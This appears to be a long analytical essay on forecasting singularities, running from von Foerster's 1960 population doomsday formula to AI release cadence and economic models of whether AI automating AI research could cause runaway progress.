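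The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, but an error range of eleven years is too wide to identify a day. The thirteenth was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was a joke. The paper's serious claim, stated in its subtitle, was that population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had for two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe it would.

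Von Foerster and colleagues used the prediction to argue for population control. They argued that technology had always kept up with population growth, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To hold the population steady, they proposed a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat", which would have to cut the birth rate by about half.

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to *Science*, and SciTechDaily quotes the verdicts "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Yet the formula predicted well for three decades. The table compares its predictions with later United Nations estimates, in billions at mid-year.

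| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

World population was slightly ahead of the doomsday curve until the early 1990s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* paper, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the publication of the doomsday paper and the date it predicted. Population fell behind the curve soon afterwards.

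But the pattern had broken much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak in the annual growth rate at about 2.3%, in 1963, somewhat higher and earlier than Johansen and Sornette's estimate above. Under the formula, the growth rate should have risen from 1.6% in 1963 to 2.1% in 1980, but by 1980 the real rate had fallen to about 1.8%. The total stayed above the curve for more than a decade longer because the fast growth of the 1960s had put it ahead. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a trend is still accelerating, since the total can match the forecast long after the acceleration has ended.

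On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Many governments were worried about too few births. The birth rate had fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly what von Foerster's group had asked for, although no peoplo-stat caused the fall. Cohen's explanation in Gibbs is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

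### How well did two thousand years of data fix the date?

Von Foerster and colleagues thought the date was robust. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Newer population estimates undermine this. Yakovenko (2025) refitted the record from 10,000 BC to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BC and then accelerated slowly. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700, growth switched to a much steeper curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data and the right type of formula would therefore have missed von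 Foerster's date by eleven centuries, because the formula's constants changed around that time.

The formula also does not fix the date precisely, even with modern data. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the constants, and suggests that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Moving the date affects the fit in nearly the same way as slightly changing k, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

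Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N against time, because any departure from hyperbolic growth then shows up as a bend in a straight line. World population follows such a line from about 1800 until about 2000, then bends away. Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of a singularity. That also looks doubtful, because the population estimate for late 2026 is already slightly higher (though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run a little lower), and the United Nations expects growth to continue until the mid-2080s, to about 10.3 billion.

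### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group had only a loose argument for why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more careful one in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In its simplest form the model makes three assumptions:

- Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
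- The supply of land is fixed, so at a given level of technology a larger population means less output per person.
- When incomes rise above subsistence, people raise more children until incomes fall back. The population is therefore always as large as technology can feed.

Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and those ideas soon make it possible to feed more people, who have still more ideas.

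Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, larger landmasses should have developed more advanced technology. The order matched this prediction when Europeans renewed contact after 1500. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. But there are only five cases, and a larger landmass has other advantages, such as more kinds of animals and plants to domesticate.

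The slowdown since the 1960s breaks the third assumption. In rich countries, higher incomes now go with fewer children, so better technology no longer produces more inventors. Kremer knew this, and a fuller version of the model lets population growth fall once incomes are high. The slowdown therefore doesn't contradict his claim about people and ideas, but it does remove the runaway process. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as a cancelled singularity and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Whether it could depends on how AI research works, which we can't learn from the population record.

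### Steps or a smooth curve?

Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of periods of roughly exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster still. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a jump was machines able to do most human work.

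A slowdown does little damage to this theory, in which growth is steady within each period. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, which is disappointing for the industrial period but doesn't rule out another jump. The theory is hard to test, however, because decades of ordinary growth would hardly count against it. It also rests on only two jumps, too few to predict the size or timing of another. Yakovenko's finding that population growth changed course around 1700 gives some support to growth in steps rather than along a single smooth hyperbola.

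David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth equation. Earlier hyperbolic models were deterministic, so they could treat a plague or a burst of invention only as an error around the curve. In Roodman's model, a lucky century makes the economy larger, which raises its later growth rate, and an unlucky century does the reverse. The model therefore produces a range of possible dates for the singularity instead of a single date.

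Roodman fitted a growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the median predicted date for infinite output was 2047. He read this as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. He concluded that we should take seriously the possibility of explosive growth and, when the model includes natural resources, of collapse.

The slowdown is a bigger problem for Roodman's model than for Hanson's theory. For output to reach infinity by the middle of the century, growth should already be well above 3% and climbing. The past fifty years can count as a run of bad luck under the model, but a simpler explanation is that Kremer's loop between people and ideas no longer works as it did. Much of the acceleration in the data comes from that loop, because the early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a guess at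 near-subsistence income. Unless something replaces the loop, the forecast of 2047 deserves little more trust than the forecast of 2026 did. AI may replace it, but then the forecast depends on evidence about AI, and the long historical record adds little.

### A singularity on a Tuesday

In early 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen applied von Foerster's method to AI, in the half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. Pedersen took five series and fitted each with the hyperbola

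y = k/(t_s − t) + c,

where t_s is the date of the singularity and k and c are constants that differ between series. The results were as follows.

| Series | Does the best fit have a finite date? |
|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | No |
| Text processed per dollar (logarithm) | No |
| Time between major model releases | No |
| Share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant | No |
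| AI papers about "emergent" behaviour in the past 12 months | Yes, a Tuesday in 2034 |

Pedersen first looked for the single singularity date that best fitted all five series together. The fit kept improving as the date moved later, so the search returned the latest date allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and a straight line fitted most of the data well. Pedersen then tested each series separately and accepted a date only if it fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers passed. Without that series, the search again returned the latest date allowed.

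These papers discuss abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI models. Their number measures researchers' interest, and perhaps the popularity of a word, so the 2034 date is not direct evidence of what AI can do. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people were "freaking out" at an accelerating one.

Most of the other series could hardly have shown a singularity, so the first half of that claim goes too far. MMLU scores and the share of code can't exceed 100%, and the Copilot series had only two data points, which a hyperbola with two free constants can fit perfectly whatever date is chosen for the singularity. Text per dollar followed a straight line only after Pedersen took its logarithm, which means the cost of using AI was falling exponentially.

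After publication, a reader found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, but the date stayed the same to the millisecond because the MMLU scores had no effect on it. A calculation can thus give a precise and stable answer even when most of its data doesn't affect the result.

The essay also gives a 95% confidence interval for its date, as von Foerster's paper gave a margin of 5.5 years. Such a range allows for scatter around the curve, but it is calculated on the assumption that the curve is a hyperbola and will remain one. World population had followed a hyperbola for about two centuries before it departed from it, a possibility the error range did not cover. A fitted date is meaningful only if the hyperbola fits the data clearly better than curves that never reach infinity, and if there is independent reason to think that whatever drives the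 growth will last until then. Epoch AI later applied the first of these tests to measures of AI capability.

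## Do shorter development cycles show that AI progress is speeding up?

People cite the time between major model releases as evidence of a singularity, although it was one of the series in which Pedersen found no sign of one. They argue that a new generation of AI once took years, then months and now weeks, so the gaps must be approaching zero. The Prosper in AI newsletter post *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* describes a release cycle "compressing from quarters to weeks" and cites Anthropic's Opus models, with version 4.6 released in February 2026, 4.7 in April and 4.8 in May.

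The gaps between releases really have shrunk. Whether progress has sped up too depends on how much each release adds.

### Four kinds of cycle

People use "cycle" for at least four lengths of time:

- the release interval, from one public model release to the next
- the training run, during which a developer's chips fit a model to its data
- the time from a researcher's idea to a public model that uses it
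- the doubling time of a capability measure, such as METR's time horizon

Releases can become more frequent while the other three stay the same. Suppose every model takes twelve months from idea to release. A lab with one team releases one model a year, but if it has twelve teams that start a month apart, it releases one every month. Google's work on Flash, its line of small, fast models, is somewhat similar. Flash models need less computing power to modify than the larger Pro models, so several research teams can test different approaches in parallel, according to Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*.

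Training runs don't have to get shorter either. A developer can produce a base model in one long run and then release several versions that differ only in the shorter training done afterward.

Only the doubling time measures progress directly. Globaia, a website that charts public data on AI, reports that METR's time horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023. That figure reflects how fast the best models have advanced, regardless of how many releases it took.

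### Counting the releases

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models released by seven labs between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. Models that a lab launched on the same day counted as one. The table gives the average gaps between releases in days.

| Year | Releases | Gap, all seven labs | Gap, Anthropic | Gap, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from March) | 8 | 38 | – | – |
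| 2024 | 12 | 29 | 116 | 103 |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 | 55 | 52 |
| 2026 (to mid-July) | 23 | 8 | 29 | 35 |

Segreto warns that the figure for all seven labs largely reflects the growing number of companies releasing models. If seven labs each release a model every 56 days, a new one comes out every 8 days on average. But the gaps between releases also shrank within Anthropic and OpenAI, and the growing number of companies can't explain that.

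The exact numbers depend on which models count as flagships. Segreto's figures for Anthropic, 55 days between releases in 2025 and 29 in 2026, match the release dates in Epoch AI's database only if the mid-sized Sonnet models and the small Haiku 4.5 are included. If only the Opus and Fable lines count, the gaps are 93 and 41 days, which is still a drop of about half.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) used a stricter definition that excluded minor updates, and counted six Anthropic releases and five OpenAI releases in the year to June 2026. That is roughly half the pace implied by Segreto's latest gaps, partly because the period includes part of 2025. Like Segreto, SwiftAlerts found that releases had become more frequent, with Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripling since 2023 and OpenAI's more than doubling. DeepSeek's pace stayed steady. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both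 report that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch's database lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, with a far higher score than Llama 4.

The time between whole model generations has shortened less dramatically. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, not 29 as Segreto says, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-6 followed in the second half of 2026, so OpenAI's generations did eventually get shorter. Google's have barely shortened. On Epoch's dates, 364 days passed between the first Gemini 1 and Gemini 2 models, and 342 between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Gemini 4 arrived 317 days after Gemini 3, on 1 October 2026.

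Google then released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, as Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports. Three of them form a product range, with Carbon for the hardest projects, Hydrogen for fast everyday work, and Neon in between. A Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison describes lists their scores on an independent index as 60 for Carbon, 54 for Hydrogen and 61 for Neon. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon, the first of the four. Neon came three weeks after Carbon and scored one point higher, though Google says it finishes tasks about three times faster. The four releases included one big gain in capability, and otherwise mostly gave users a wider choice of speed and price.

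Segreto also extends the trend to project a new model every day by around 2030 for the industry, 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI. Google would never get there on its 2026 trend, because the gaps between its releases had widened. Even if these projections came true, they would not describe a singularity, because a gap that halves every year never reaches zero and the number of releases only grows exponentially. To reach zero at a fixed date, the gaps would have to shrink like the doubling times in the earlier hyperbolic example.

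### One jump or a hundred slices

Suppose that a year from now a lab will be able to build a model that scores 20 points higher than today's best on an index such as Epoch's. It could wait and release that model at the end of the year, or it could release a hundred versions along the way, one every three or four days, each 0.2 points better than the last. Capability rises by 20 points over the year either way, but in the second case a chart of release dates would show a hundred times as many releases, and a count of new records would be a hundred times higher.

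Something similar happened with GPT-5, which scored 24 points above the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index but only 2.5 points above the best of the models OpenAI had released in between. Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, recalls that some users had expected a breakthrough and found the improvement incremental. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same model would have looked like a much bigger advance.

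Companies have commercial reasons to release smaller updates more often. A June post on Willison's weblog (2026) points out that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top four companies were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Under the usual chess-rating formula, people would prefer the first-placed model to the fourth only about 53% of the time. A small update can therefore be worth releasing because it can put a company in the lead. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* describes Google's move to monthly releases as a way to match its competitors.

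The interval between releases has also shrunk because labs now put out numbered updates between flagship models, instead of saving their improvements for an annual release. Segreto notes that a lab can make this switch only once, so halving the interval again will need another cause, such as faster training or automated research.

Release dates can also hide progress. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 in stages after the White House raised security concerns. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 26, 2026* (2026), a newsletter that treats the singularity as already under way, passed on one observer's remark that this slows labs' releases but not their training. A lab that holds back its best models would appear to slow down even if its research were speeding up.

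### Gain per release, divided by the interval

The correct test combines the size of the steps with their frequency:

rate of progress = gain per release ÷ release interval.

Progress accelerates when this ratio rises. Segreto looks for a shrinking gap together with a steady jump per release. That would certainly show acceleration, but progress can also accelerate while the jumps get smaller, as long as they shrink more slowly than the gaps. In the example below, the gap halves each time.

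| Interval (months) | Gain, steady case | Points per year | Gain, accelerating case | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 6.75 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 5.06 | 40.5 |

In the steady case, the gain per release halves along with the interval between releases, so progress continues at the same speed. In the accelerating case, the interval also halves but the gain falls by only a quarter, so progress becomes 50% faster with each release. Users might still complain that each new model is a smaller improvement than the last.

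If either pattern continued forever, infinitely many releases would fit into 24 months, but capability would rise by only 24 points in the steady case and 48 in the accelerating one. Intervals that shrink to zero by a fixed date therefore aren't enough to make capability infinite. The gains per release would also have to not shrink, or shrink slowly enough that their sum had no limit.

The Opus models show how the test works on real data. The scores and dates come from Epoch.

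| Model | Days since previous Opus | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Opus 5 | 57 | 3.9 | 25 |

The shortest interval was not the one with the fastest progress. But Epoch's scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, which is more than some of these gains, so the rate for a single release means little. Averaging over several releases helps. (The test also assumes that a point stands for the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, which is open to doubt.)

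We can measure the pace of the whole industry using the models that set a new record on Epoch's index. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, records came 66 days apart on average and added 2.7 points each. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they came 44 days apart and added 1.8 points each. The time between records and the gain per record both shrank by a third, so progress ran at about 15 points a year in both periods. The match is partly luck, because starting the second period one record later gives rates of 13 and 18 points a year. A modest acceleration is therefore possible. Epoch's straight line through all thirteen records rises by 14 points a year.

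The following months show even more clearly that release frequency is a poor measure of progress. In Epoch AI's rankings, the June record stood until 1 September. That 84-day wait for a new record was the longest since early 2025. At least twenty models in Epoch's database came out between 10 June and mid-August, but none beat the record.

The record then rose from 163 in June to 174 in November, the score Globaia gives for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a rate of roughly 26 points a year. It could be the start of a real acceleration, but it rests heavily on one model, and Epoch refits the index as it adds results, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. Extending Epoch's straight line to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% range that just reaches 174.

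### How daily interpolation removes release frequency

Curves fitted to release data usually use one point per model, so a period with many releases counts for more than a quiet one. When Epoch AI compared growth curves, it checked whether this mattered. In one method, it drew a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and fitted the curves to the daily values along those lines instead of to the models.

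Suppose two records are 60 days apart and the second is 3 points higher. A straight line between them rises 0.05 points per day. If the lab had released the same improvement in six half-point steps, ten days apart, the line would be identical and the period would still count as 60 days. Carrying the best score forward until the next record would work less well, because the six steps would then give an average score 1.25 points higher over those 60 days than the single release would.

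Epoch's main conclusions held with and without interpolation, so the acceleration it found around the arrival of reasoning models is not a by-product of more frequent releases. But interpolation can't fill in models that labs keep private, and it doesn't correct for lucky measurement errors. The more models labs release, the more likely one is to set a record through such an error, which could make progress look slightly faster than it is.

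### Could shorter cycles cause faster progress?

Short release intervals are poor evidence of acceleration, but they might help cause it. SwiftAlerts describes how this would work. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own tool, Codex, in a similar way. Each model helps to build its successor, so a shorter cycle makes that help available sooner.

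Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, predicted in June 2026 that if even weak self-improvement is possible, labs that have it would release models and products at a rising pace. He saw this only at Anthropic and OpenAI, and SwiftAlerts' count showed the same. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would also produce this pattern.

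Google's releases soon showed how hard it is to separate these explanations. The company released four Flash models in 106 days between May and September. When it announced the last one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it credited AI agents that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". In the same months, its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June release date. Shao, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Google discarded internal versions of Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash, and that it had been moving researchers and computing power into coding since the start of the year. On Epoch's index, the second of the Flash models scored no higher than the first, and the third gained about three points. The agents may well have helped, but we can't work out how much from the release dates.

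Shorter cycles can also speed up research only so much. Suppose a lab's research advances steadily and its staff always use the latest finished model. If the lab finishes one model a year, their tools are on average six months behind the research. If it finishes one a month, they are half a month behind. Staff would get better tools five and a half months sooner, which could make a real difference. Going from monthly to daily models would gain only another two weeks. Staff can also use a model before its public release, so the relevant delay is the time the lab takes to get it working internally. Once that delay is short, any further acceleration has to come from models that contribute more to research than their predecessors did.

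## Could AI that improves AI set off runaway progress?

When AI does AI research, better AI gets more research done, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Economists compare these two effects using a standard growth model, which gives an exact condition for runaway progress.

### The runaway condition

Let A be the quality of AI software. One measure of A is how little computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training time needed to predict text as well as the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. Let R be the amount of research going into AI. The growth rate of A is then

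g = θ·R^λ·A^(−β),

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra research speeds things up. If λ = 1, twice the research makes progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research team can achieve.

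With a fixed human staff, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the formula shows that g varies as A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. (This is the earlier power law dy/dt = k·yʳ, with r = 1 + λ − β.)

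The table shows how many years each doubling of A takes if the first takes one year.

| Doubling | λ − β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0.35 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Fifth | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| First ten together | 3.3 | 10 | 75 |
| All future doublings | 3.4 | no limit | no limit |

In the right-hand column, progress slows even though machines do all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow.

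The left-hand column reaches infinity after 3.4 years only because the formula applies every improvement as soon as someone finds it. By the ninth doubling, the whole cycle takes 23 days, and by the twenty-first it takes less than nine hours. Ord points out that a singularity in this sense is impossible unless the generation time, the time needed to complete one loop, rapidly approaches zero. If each new model needs even a few weeks of training, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would stay finite. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate keeps rising without additional people or chips.

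### Chalmers and Thorstad

Chalmers's 2010 version of Good's argument relied on a premise much like λ ≥ β. He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% better than its designers could then build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. In support, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the gap in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

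David Thorstad, also a philosopher, replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that a claim this strong needs far more evidence than its defenders have offered. He gave several reasons to expect the growth to falter:

- Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures.
- One slow step, such as an experiment, can hold up a whole process.
- Chips and energy run into physical limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has bought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

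Felten made a similar point about chess in his series for Princeton CITP. He calculated that if intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows as T·log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth.

Thorstad is right that the Turing example proves little. It covers a single step, taken when computing had hardly begun and the easy ideas were still undiscovered, whereas Chalmers needs his premise to hold for many successive steps. But the objections don't show that the premise is false. The growth model already includes diminishing returns, as β, and still allows runaway progress if λ is larger than β. So we need to know how steeply returns diminish, and that can be estimated.

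### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

When a technology grows at a steady rate, the extra research must exactly offset the extra difficulty. In the model, this means λ·g_R = β·g, where g_R is the growth rate of research input. Rearranging gives

λ/β = g/g_R.

This ratio is the number of times the technology doubles each time research input doubles. If it is above 1 and AI takes over the research, the simple model predicts runaway progress.

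*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known evidence on the subject. It reported that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those years, while research effort doubled only a little over four times, so λ/β was about 5, well above the threshold. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply a ratio of about a third, well below it. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so that finding alone doesn't settle whether progress could run away, though people often cite it as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

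AI software seems to lie between the two. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, have estimated the ratio for several kinds of program by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. Their estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. For computer vision, they found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

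Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research group Forethought, started from the computer-vision figure and adjusted it for a scenario where AI does the research and the chip supply is fixed.

| Step | Running estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after initial training, such as better prompting | 4 |
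| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware offers fresh, easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish more steeply as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is just above the threshold, but it depends far more on the five adjustments, most of which are educated guesses, than on the initial measurement. Two of them nearly triple the estimate, and the other three together cut the new total by 70%. Davidson gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the ratio has a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

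*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software alone can sustain accelerating progress.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler method and got an even less decisive answer. They estimated that software efficiency and research input (both staff and experimental computing) had each been tripling every year, which puts the ratio at 1. But they also list published estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 1.5 times a year for initial training at small scale (2.5 times at the largest scale) to 10 times a year for everything a developer does. If research input triples each year, these estimates put the ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

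### What if experiments are the bottleneck?

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with experiments taking up the rest. If AI supplies a million new researchers but no new chips, those researchers may have to wait for one another's experiments to finish.

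How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Let L be research labour and E the computing available for experiments. In what economists call the Cobb-Douglas case,

R = L^γ·E^(1−γ),

where γ is labour's share of research spending. If E is fixed and L rises with A, the growth rate varies as A^(γλ−β), so runaway progress requires λ/β to exceed 1/γ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula of this kind for technology in general, and sets γ at 0.7 because about 70% of US research spending goes on labour. The threshold would then be 1.4 instead of 1. At AI companies labour's share looks smaller. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up only about a third of the cost of training a model, and with γ = 1/3 the threshold rises to 3.

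In the Cobb-Douglas case, more labour always helps, though by less and less. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, adding labour soon stops helping. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 0 when each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour. The next table shows how research input changes when only labour grows, with labour and experiments weighted equally.

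| AI labour | Research input, σ = 1 | Research input, σ = 0.5 | Research input, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, a million times as much labour doesn't quite double research input, R. After that, R barely rises while A keeps rising, so growth slows however clever the AI researchers are. Any σ below 1 eventually has this effect unless someone adds chips.

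In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if it is a good substitute for researchers, developers should have shifted heavily towards it. In the first model, developers had done so, and labour and computing came out as strong substitutes. A second model accounted for useful experiments getting larger as the best models do. Its estimate of σ was about 0, which would mean that extra labour without extra computing achieves almost nothing.

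The two models give opposite answers from the same companies' data. The second reflects a real constraint, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing at full scale has become far more expensive. But it may overstate that constraint. Davidson argues that developers' growing supply of chips has not let them run more full-scale experiments, because full scale has grown just as fast. If that is right, and if such experiments were the strict bottleneck, research input would hardly have risen and progress should have slowed, but it did not. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, or learn to predict large-scale results from small ones.

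Another dependence on computing could prove harder to avoid. Some algorithms bring large gains only when developers train very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of the algorithms, A. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. Beyond that point, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. They cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that past progress in AI algorithms has favoured large scales. But they suggest this may be because developers expected more chips and looked for algorithms to suit them. If no more chips were coming, researchers might look for improvements that don't require larger scales, and find them.

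The chip supply won't stay fixed either. Forethought describes two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI and robots build more of them. There is also a commercial loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more computing. These loops could relieve the bottleneck, but they would probably run more slowly than the software loop, because building factories and power stations takes longer than copying software.

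### The parts that AI can't do

Human labour can be a bottleneck too if AI can do most but not all research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do.

If people must still do 10% of the work and no other work can substitute for it, even unlimited AI labour would make research at most ten times as fast, because the human part would take as long as before. Running more copies of the same AI can't raise this limit, but a more capable AI that took over half of the remaining human work would double it. This limit is a problem for the simplest form of the runaway argument, in which doubling efficiency counts as doubling research.

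AI may also be much better at improving some parts of a model than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the search for improvements to picking apples, some low and some high. AI agents should do well where they can try ideas cheaply, for example by refining prompts or the software around a model. They should find initial training harder to improve, because each test is slow and expensive.

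If so, early gains could come quickly and then run out. Suppose a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, and people inside a company would have trouble telling it from acceleration that lasts.

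Progress could also accelerate sharply in one area and barely change in others. The feedback loop requires only abilities useful for improving algorithms, and those may be unusually easy to train because a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in these narrow abilities than in all areas, though a narrow system might discover a way of learning that also works everywhere else.

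### How strong is the loop now?

In a July 2026 METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham listed shortages of data, computing and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

The paper itself attempts a rough measurement. It breaks the loop into three links and multiplies their strengths:

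1. how much software improves when research input rises (the ratio λ/β, which they take to be 1)
2. how much a more capable model raises research input
3. how much better software raises the capability of the next model

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. For the third link, the paper uses the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to double research input, which the paper calculates as about 15% more research per point.

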